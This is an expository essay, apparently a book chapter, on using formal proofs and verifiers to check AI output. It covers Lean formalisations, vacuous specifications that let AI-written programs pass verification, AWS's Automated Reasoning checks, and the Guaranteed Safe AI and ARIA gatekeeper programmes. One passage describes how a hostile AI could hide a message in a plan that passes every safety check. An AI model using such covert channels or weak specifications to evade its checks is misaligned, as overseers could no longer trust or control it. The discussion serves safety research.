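People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. For AlphaProof's training, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems. Mistakes there did little harm, because Lean can still check proofs of a mistranslated problem. A mistake in translating an Olympiad problem would have been much worse, because AlphaProof could then have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement.

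### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's original proof, from 1995, was 129 pages long, and mathematicians had expected formalising it to take years. Dozens of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the Lean version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about which part to do next.

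The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind the platform, describes its main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can pick an unproved statement and work on it without knowing much about the rest of the tree.

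Lean guarantees that Fermat's Last Theorem, as stated, follows from its three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof contains no "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean temporarily accept a gap. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

That last check matters because a tiny slip can change a theorem completely. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

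aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is greater than 2. If somebody typed a in place of b, the theorem would say that 2aⁿ = cⁿ has no solution, which a good student can prove in a few lines. Lean would accept the student's proof, and the file could still have the name "Fermat's Last Theorem".

A person still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these are whole numbers, addition and powers, and nobody needs to read the other 13 million lines. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that nobody could trust a 20,000-line machine proof because nobody would read it. They seem to have been wrong about trust, at least for theorems this easy to state. But people also read proofs to learn from them. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said that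 we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but everything about what formalisation can now do.

Definitions can also mislead a careful reader. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since no natural number is negative, and dividing by zero gives 0. These conventions are harmless to those who know them, but a newcomer could misread a formula that relies on them.

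The human proof of the classification of the finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, and mathematicians build all other finite groups from the simple ones. The theorem places each finite simple group in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024), one contributor thought that formalising the classification would make a good standard challenge for AI and that getting people to do it would be hopeless. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had formalised the proof.

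van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, had earlier written out the theorem's statement in Lean without a proof, and his slides give a sense of what a reader would have to check. The statement itself is short, but every family in it needs a definition. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy, where one wrong symbol can produce a different group. An error that leaves out a real group should make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A definition that is too broad is more dangerous. If one family accidentally included every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept it at once.

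Van Doorn's version also had an extra axiom, "omitted", which supplies a proof of any statement. That was sensible for a project about writing statements down, but it would also make Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1. A reader therefore has to check the list of axioms as well as the definitions.

### Programs that arrive with proofs

Software is a harder case, because few programs have a specification as short as the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. Language models have become good at the proof. The benchmark DafnyBench gives them a program and its specification in the language Dafny, and they have to restore the missing hints that Dafny's verifier needs. The best success rate in the original study was about 68 percent. *Automating Formal Verification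 with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that it later rose to about 89 percent for the strongest single model and to 96 percent for all the tested models together.

Results are far lower when the model has to write everything. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 687 programming exercises from the VeriContest benchmark, where success means getting from the description to a correct verified program. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.88 percent in single attempts and GPT-5.5 scored 5.51 percent. Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which uses Opus 4.7 with repeated repairs, reached 7.79 percent. Neither model is its maker's newest, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the three had different numbers of tries. Still, all three scores are far below 89 percent, partly because the model now has to decide what to prove.

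A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by requiring very little of the program. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, the specification is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result. For the list 5, 3, 7, four possible postconditions allow the following results.

| Postcondition | Results it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
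| The result is at least 0 | 0, 7, 1,000 and many others |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 7, 1,000 and many others |
| The same, and the result is in the list | 7 |

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the second postcondition, so a verifier will correctly accept it. Maurer predicted in 1979 that verified programs would "work to rule" in this way.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens with an existing method, in which a language model writes Dafny that a compiler then turns into Python. They reproduced the method with Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. For those programs, Dafny had verified properties such as termination, but little about whether the programs did what they were supposed to do. Only 1.9 percent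 had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the accompanying specification. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a good postcondition can be written out in full without referring to such a definition. The 94.7 percent figure is stronger evidence, though it partly reflects the example in the method's prompt, which has no postcondition either.

A simple program can detect missing postconditions in under ten milliseconds. Vempaty and colleagues built this test into their system, so everything it certifies has a postcondition tied to the specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of its certified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.8 percent failed on another. Most of these failures probably come from specifications that don't match the exercise, although a faulty test or compiler could produce the same result. Running the postcondition on known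 wrong answers catches some weak specifications. For the list above, a tester would check whether the postcondition rejects 0.

### Checking answers in ordinary language

Most of what people ask language models isn't mathematics or code. Before logic can be used to check an ordinary answer, a person or a program has to translate it into formal notation, a step called formalisation. The best-known commercial attempt at this is Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS. An, Bayless and colleagues, who built the system, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, using a park's admission prices as the example.

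In low season, admission costs $37.50. Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors may pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but using credits reduces the discount to 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to what the visitor actually spends. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can afford admission, and it replies that she can't.

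The system checks the reply as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model turns the park's written policy into variables, such as "is it low season", and logical rules that connect them. Staff can inspect the rules, test them and correct them.
2. When the chatbot answers, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (she is a senior, it is low season, she has $35.40) and a conclusion (she can't enter).
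3. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, compares the translations. If they disagree in meaning, the system reports the answer as ambiguous.
4. The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the answer is valid. If the conclusion is false in every case, the answer is invalid.

Here the solver finds cases of both kinds. Without credits the price is 0.6 × 37.50 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, so she is 35 cents short. With credits the price is 0.75 × 37.50 + 10 = $38.125. She buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, so she can get in with six cents left. The system therefore doesn't approve the chatbot's answer, and it returns both cases as an explanation. An and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet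 3.7 and Opus 4.1, to judge the same answer, and both called it valid.

One strength of solvers is that they detect even an unusual combination of rules that makes an answer wrong, provided the rules and the question are encoded correctly.

### What "up to 99%" measured

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a language model's response is accurate, and said that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". At the full launch, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99 percent figure.

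The announcements don't define this accuracy. The figure in An and colleagues' paper that fits it is one they call soundness, which here has a looser meaning than it does for a proof checker:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked).

In the test, the system judged each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times, making 1,689 decisions. The answer was right in 1,131 of these and wrong in 558. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical system that rejects every answer.

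| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One language-model judge with longer reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
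| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

At its strictest setting, the system approved 15 percent of the right answers, and 10 of the 179 answers it approved (5.6 percent) were wrong. Describing this as "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is misleading, because someone relying on an approval would want to know how often approved answers are wrong.

An and colleagues give a reasonable defence of their measure. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often the check will approve a wrong answer. If an answer fails the check, the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a person. An and colleagues are also open about the low approval rate, and they used policies that nobody had corrected by hand. When people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy, the share of right answers approved rose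 from 25 to 45.5 percent and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But that test had only 62 cases, and people had used some of them while making the corrections.

In the main test, An and colleagues produced most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real mistakes may look different. There appear to be no published independent tests of the product.

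AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, makes more careful claims than the announcements. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. The sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The medical expert system MYCIN had a similar limitation, since it had no symbol for death. The product also reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software must handle bad answers.

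### How much a wrong translation costs

A simple calculation illustrates the general pattern. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and 5 percent of the translations into logic are unfaithful, meaning that the logic differs in meaning from the text. Assume that the solver makes no mistakes and, as the worst case, that every unfaithful translation reverses the verdict.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
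|---|---|---|
| 800 right answers | 760 | 40 |
| 200 wrong answers | 10 | 190 |

The check accepts 770 answers and 10 of them are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to 1.3 percent. Many businesses would accept losing 40 right answers for such a large improvement. But the result is statistical and depends on the translator, so improving the solver cannot eliminate all 10 errors.

The example's five percent error rate for formalisation may be optimistic. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that 83.3 percent of 108 formalised steps from arguments about programs were correct when inspected by hand. At that rate, the check in the example would reject 133 right answers and accept about 700 answers, of which 33 (4.8 percent) would be wrong.

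Retrying helps with Lean, but it makes things worse when a bad translation can let a wrong answer pass. If a chatbot revises a wrong answer ten times, and each version is still wrong and has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Amazon's system performed fairly well in a test by An and colleagues, in which a language model could revise rejected answers up to ten times. Of 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, one ended with an approved answer, compared with nine when three language models served as judges.

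### Finding unfaithful translations

The solver can't find these translation errors on its own. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, compared 950 translations by language models with reference versions. In 260 cases (27 percent), the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but meant something different, for instance because "greater than" had become "less than". The 950 were not a random sample, so 27 percent isn't a general error rate. Still, a right verdict is poor evidence of a right translation, much as right answers in training were poor evidence that a network had learned what "pedestrian" means.

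Singh and colleagues trained a language model to spot such errors. Given a faithful and an unfaithful translation, it scores the faithful one higher about 96 percent of the time. This is useful, but it means that the step the logic was supposed to make safe depends on another neural network.

Another way to test a translation into logic is to translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had language models turn 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, put the logic back into English, and formalise that English again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Before any repairs, the formulas were equivalent for only 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the kind of law. A mismatch could come from an error in any of the three steps, so these figures don't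 measure how often the first translation was wrong. Automatic repairs raised the share of equivalent formulas to between 79 and 95 percent.

The two formulas can agree even when the translation is wrong. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version will lack it too, and the formulas will still match. By a rough automatic measure, about 16 percent of the rules that passed had drifted from the original. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using the results in safety-critical systems unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

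Sometimes a translation of a rule into formal logic doesn't have to be exact. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) consider the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One formalisation demands a certificate from both sides, and a weaker one accepts any valid credential. A company that enforces the rule can accept a formula that is too strict, since it will only turn away some legitimate requests, but one that is too weak lets violations through. A customer who merely relies on the rule should instead avoid a formula that is too strict, because it would assume more than the rule promises.

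Acar and Goldweber's method uses a solver to order the candidate formulas from strongest to weakest. It starts with a strong one and moves down a step at a time, asking a language model whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows would still obey the rule. On 20 security rules that experts had judged, the method never chose a formula too weak to enforce the rule, while taking the most common translation did so for five. Among another 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices and say there may be more. They proved in Lean that the method is safe if the language model never wrongly answers yes, as it presumably did in those three cases.

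The number of errors a check misses also depends on what it can check for. *Can You Check That?* (2026) tested several automatic checks on computer-network tasks. When an input contained an explicit contradiction, the check accepted no wrong answers. When a model translated an operator's intentions into network policy, 5.6 percent of the accepted results were wrong, because the check could detect invented names and missing clauses but not a wrong meaning. On two other datasets, the figure was close to 30 percent.

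### Rules for agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that call tools, such as a program that issues refunds. A tool call is easier to check than a paragraph of advice because it is already formal. A refund call, for example, names a function and gives definite values for the order, the amount and the account.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system that turns a shop's written policy into checks on an agent's actions. A language model translates each rule into a small program beforehand and lists the situations in which it should run. One rule in the paper's test material allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original means of payment. When the agent asks for a refund, the program for this rule looks up the order and compares the account used to pay with the one that would receive the refund. Engineers put the same kind of run-time monitor around neural flight controllers.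 Nobody has to formalise a conversation while the customer waits, and people can review each program once and reuse it.

Amazon uses Cedar, a language for writing access rules, to control agents on its AgentCore service. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents a way for language models to write such rules with a verifier's help. *VERAFI* (2025) takes a weaker approach to financial rules. It formalises them and puts them in the agent's instructions as guidance, but does not check the agent's output against them. This may make the agent follow the rules more often, but does not prevent it from breaking them.

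A program that does block forbidden calls enforces a narrow property. In the refund example, it ensures that money for a cancelled order goes only to the account that paid, provided the shop's records are right and every refund passes through the check. The agent can still cancel the wrong order or tell the customer something false about her rights. Policies also contain instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction", which *interwhen* cites as hard to check reliably.

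The checks also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. If a task takes ten tool calls, and the program wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted calls, about 10 percent of tasks will hit at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The agent may find another permitted way to finish, or it may have to hand over to a person. Other refusals are correct, such as refusing to send a customer's refund to a different card. A fair test would count forbidden actions and completed legitimate tasks separately, because an agent could avoid breaking any refund rules by never issuing a refund.

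## Guaranteed safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme, 2023–2026

Since 2023, a group of researchers has argued that a powerful AI should have to supply a proof of safety before it does anything that could cause serious harm. They are thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, and they assume that it may be hostile or may work for someone who is.

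Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest version of the claim in *Provably safe systems*, writing that building AGI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee that people keep control of it. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem, and proofs are easy to check. One program that checks proofs in the formal language Metamath is only 300 lines long.

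Under their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. A worldwide standard would then require powerful computers to run only programs with such a proof. Neural networks would help find the algorithms, but most of the finished programs would not be neural networks, because these are too messy to verify. Drones, laboratories and DNA synthesisers would have similar restrictions. In one example, terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. The design program, the computer chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to work.

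Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof can guarantee safety starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This is right for a completely described machine. But the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't cover attacks that the description leaves out, such as overheating the chip. The claim is also close to true by definition, because if a guarantee means a proof, only a proof can provide one. This doesn't show that anyone can get proofs of the properties that matter most.

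Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. They thought the last two steps were the hard ones. They set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and began with easier ones, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Most of the later dispute is about whether they were right about which steps are hard.

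### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A year later both men joined 15 other researchers in describing a more general scheme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, used "guaranteed safe" for any AI system whose safety case has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model
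- a verifier, which shows that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the model.

The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands. It proposes an action, and a "gatekeeper" lets the action through only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to verify the enormous network itself. The verifier can prove that the chance of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible.

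Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A few of the levels show the range.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the property holds in every possible world |
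| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, which an unreadable AI interprets | 4: logical rules whose concepts come from neural networks | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a calculation that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

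"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. With a level 10 verifier and a level 1 world model, the proof would be perfect, but the simulator it describes might be wrong. A level 4 specification has the same grounding problem as networks that learn the concept "pedestrian" from driving decisions.

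Their case against relying on tests is stronger than their case that guarantees are achievable. They point out that OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4 percent per decade fail now that engineers understand the theory better. This is a good reason to develop theory, but bridge engineers, unlike AI developers, do not face opponents searching for conditions they failed to consider.

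### An AI that balances a power grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of doing this in Britain at £7 billion for 2022–23, so even a small improvement would be valuable. Suppose that every half-hour an AI proposes a plan for which power stations and batteries to use, and a gatekeeper checks each plan before it takes effect.

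British mains electricity alternates at about 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. If a power station fails, the other generators slow down and the frequency falls. Let the specification be that the frequency stays above 49.5 hertz if any one station fails. The world model includes the standard equation for how fast the frequency starts to fall, in hertz per second:

rate = 50 × P / (2K),

where P is the missing power and K is the energy stored in the spinning machinery. If P is 1 gigawatt and K is 150 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 0.17 hertz per second, and the frequency would reach the limit in three seconds. Suppose the AI's plan keeps batteries ready to replace the lost gigawatt smoothly over two seconds. The average shortfall during that time is half a gigawatt, so the frequency falls by about 0.17 hertz, to 49.83. The verifier repeats this for every station and every level of demand that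 the model allows, and the gatekeeper accepts the plan.

The proof depends on assumptions at every stage.

| Where the assumption enters | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A steady frequency is what people want | The plan keeps the frequency up by cutting off a hospital |
| World model, equipment | Only one station fails at a time | Lightning disables two |
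| World model, people | Demand stays within the predicted range | Millions of people boil kettles at half-time in a football match |
| Starting data | The batteries are charged | A faulty meter reports that a flat battery is full |
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs | It has a bug |
| Operation | The control room carries out the plan that the verifier checked | An intruder alters the plan afterwards |

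Dalrymple and colleagues' model would allow any behaviour within a set range, rather than predict what each person will do, and the plan would have to be safe for every behaviour in that range. This is a sensible way to handle people, provided their behaviour stays in the range. But a wide range is expensive, because the plan has to hold enough reserve for the worst case. If the range is as cautious as the margins grid engineers already use, the AI may not save much of the £7 billion.

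The model itself may also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 for each half-hour. Over a day of 48 half-hours, the proof holds with a probability of at least 99.5 percent. Over a year of 17,520 half-hours, this lower bound falls to 17 percent. The true probability could be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. To promise 99 percent for a year in this way, engineers would have to show that the model goes wrong no more than about once a century. They can't prove that mathematically, so they would need evidence about real grids.

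Dalrymple and colleagues recommend guarantees that cover short periods, with a Simplex-style backup controller that takes over if the model's predictions stop matching what happens.

### Bengio's cautious predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the 17, has proposed a different kind of gatekeeper. A neural network would be trained to weight many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the evidence, so people would not have to write one world model. The network would have no goals of its own. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

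Suppose an agent plans to switch off a transmission line for repairs, and the predictor finds three theories about how this will affect the neighbouring lines.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| The other lines have plenty of capacity | 90% | 0.1% |
| They are close to their limits | 8% | 1% |
| One of them has a hidden fault | 2% | 50% |

A guard that used only the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or about 1.2 percent, and most of that comes from the least likely theory. Bengio's guard would refuse the action if the limit were 1 percent.

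This deals with uncertainty better than a single model does, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Exact calculation over all theories is usually infeasible, so a neural network has to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues say the approximation should approach the right answer as the network gets larger and trains for longer. This guarantee reaches only level 6 or 7 on their scale for verifiers. The network might miss the hidden fault altogether when it matters, and the estimate would then be 0.2 percent. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

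### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both papers in 2024. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, quoted and answered much of it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She was helping to run ARIA's programme at the time.

Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology and society have no complete set of rules to put into symbols. Even with such rules, engineers would need detailed data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body. He noted that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander came with a formal guarantee, but that it covered only the program, not the landing itself. He thought that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading team could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

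Ammann replies that safety needs a correct limit rather than an exact prediction. Even with incomplete data, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The grid example works this way, since nobody has to know which kettles are on. This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions quite well for engineered systems, but less convincingly for biology.

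Tegmark and Omohundro had written that a design program would refuse to produce any biochemical design that wasn't provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds added in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

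The two defenders gave different answers. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, said that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. Engineers could probably build that, but the board would then be judging what is safe. Ammann's version keeps more of the original promise. A program would check each of a virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also wouldn't detect crop diseases. She says the full system she has in mind is beyond current capabilities.

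Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection was that the scheme moves the problem without solving it, because its supporters still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time examining particular threats directly. The defenders answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least writes them down. This is a real advantage, because a grid engineer can dispute the statement "only one station fails at a time" but can't dispute a list of weights in the same way. The written assumptions may still be false, however.

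Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. But the AI needs to predict only the results of its own plan, and can change the plan when something goes wrong, whereas the gatekeeper needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read or check.

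An AI might also hide a message in a plan that passes every formal safety test. If 1,024 different plans would pass, its choice among them can convey 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann would require a proof that the solution is unique, for instance that it is the cheapest safe plan. The AI could then only supply the plan or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. This approach suits grids and timetables, but it would not work for an essay or a piece of advice, where there is no unique right answer to prove.

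In her post, she describes the approach as best suited to well-understood fields where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and says it is not promising for chatbots. The 2024 paper gave more ambitious examples, including a household robot, a program that diagnoses diseases, and an AI that stabilises the climate.

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper took shape and turned down an offer to be an author. In a comment on Ammann's post, he complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. This seems to be the best of the objections, because the high stakes are a good reason to fund the research but do not make human conversation any easier to specify.

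He also wrote that monitors are an excellent idea but would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. This is too harsh, because a guarantee depends on its assumptions, and monitors can check whether they still hold. He called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought the criticism was unfair less than a year after the paper, when ARIA and others were funding projects that would test the approach.

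### ARIA's change of course

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as director and £59 million to spend over four years. The programme aimed to give AI the kind of safety assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The Next Web (2024) reported that the agency intended to have a proof of concept in one field, possibly grid balancing, by the end of the programme.

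The programme also had a political purpose. A successful demonstration was supposed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. An early ARIA thesis discussed joint workshops and shared funding with partners abroad.

ARIA divided the work into three areas. Mathematicians and computer scientists would create languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 such theory projects, many in very abstract mathematics. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could use these languages. Other teams would apply the results, and nine of these teams had received funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

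In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer had suggested stopping the phase immediately. Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills he had planned to fund.

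ARIA then dropped the planned second round of grants for physical applications such as grids, though the existing teams could finish their work. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann replaced him as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds on its programme page that the original plan allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they had since made it available.

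Faster progress helps the technical plan, because better models write better proofs. But the loss of agreement damages the plan's purpose, and better tools can't make up for that, because a gatekeeper can't protect against an AI whose owner doesn't use one.

### What ARIA is building now

The £18 million went to the tools. The main one is a shared store of models, specifications and proofs for large numbers of AI agents to use at once. Existing proof software is designed for a person editing text files. In the new system, an agent could add a theorem only with a proof that a small trusted checker accepts. The theory teams are working on a common language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks.

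Ammann expects that as agents take over the proofs, people will have to trust little besides the specifications and assumptions. Part of the money therefore goes to software that helps people inspect these, for example by showing a surprising case that a specification permits. Another part goes to research on whose preferences a specification should reflect. She thinks a direct proof of stability may not be feasible for a neural network that controls a power grid, and suggests learned certificates of the kind that researchers have so far verified for small control tasks.

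The first target is security software. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In May 2026, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million for verified security components more generally.

In the call, ARIA explains why proofs suit this field. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes the software do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. The world model mostly describes the computer, whose behaviour people designed, so it doesn't need to cover things like kettles or viruses. ARIA again cites HACMS as evidence that this works.

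This kind of proof has been rare because it takes so much work. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or between one and two lines per working day. AI has greatly reduced that work. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which standard language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. The models were given the specifications, which probably explains much of the difference from the single-digit scores on VeriContest, where models had to write their own.

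Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives a more practical example. A team working on Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. A program that left every file uncompressed would also satisfy this property. Ammann writes that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

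One of ARIA's suggested targets for a security proof is the program that controls which devices may connect to each other over WireGuard, a protocol many organisations use to link staff and machines over the internet through encrypted connections. Engineers would prove that only authorised devices can ever learn about or reach a protected machine, even after somebody changes a key or withdraws a device's permission. The proof would take people's identities as given, so if a thief persuaded the help desk to register his laptop under an employee's name, the program would admit the laptop without violating the theorem.

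ARIA acknowledges this limit. Its estimate of the possible benefit excludes trickery, badly configured systems and tampering by suppliers, and attributes only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks to the remaining causes. It also plans to pay an independent team £2 million to £3 million to attack the verified systems in order to expose incomplete specifications and false assumptions. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to build and prove, the attackers have one week, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target.

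By December 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight security projects, whose subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call had set 1 September as the first starting date, so the projects have had little time to produce anything. ARIA's programme page describes only one project outcome, which comes from the older applications work. A team studying the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. This work is useful preparation for having an AI run a supply chain under a guarantee, but it has not yet achieved that.

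### A retreat and a success

The change of course partly bears out Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction that AI would soon write programs and proofs far faster than people could. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning phase because this was happening without its help. Tegmark and Omohundro were less accurate about which steps would remain hard. Now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty has shifted to the specification and the world model, as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds predicted, and ARIA has chosen a field where both are unusually manageable.

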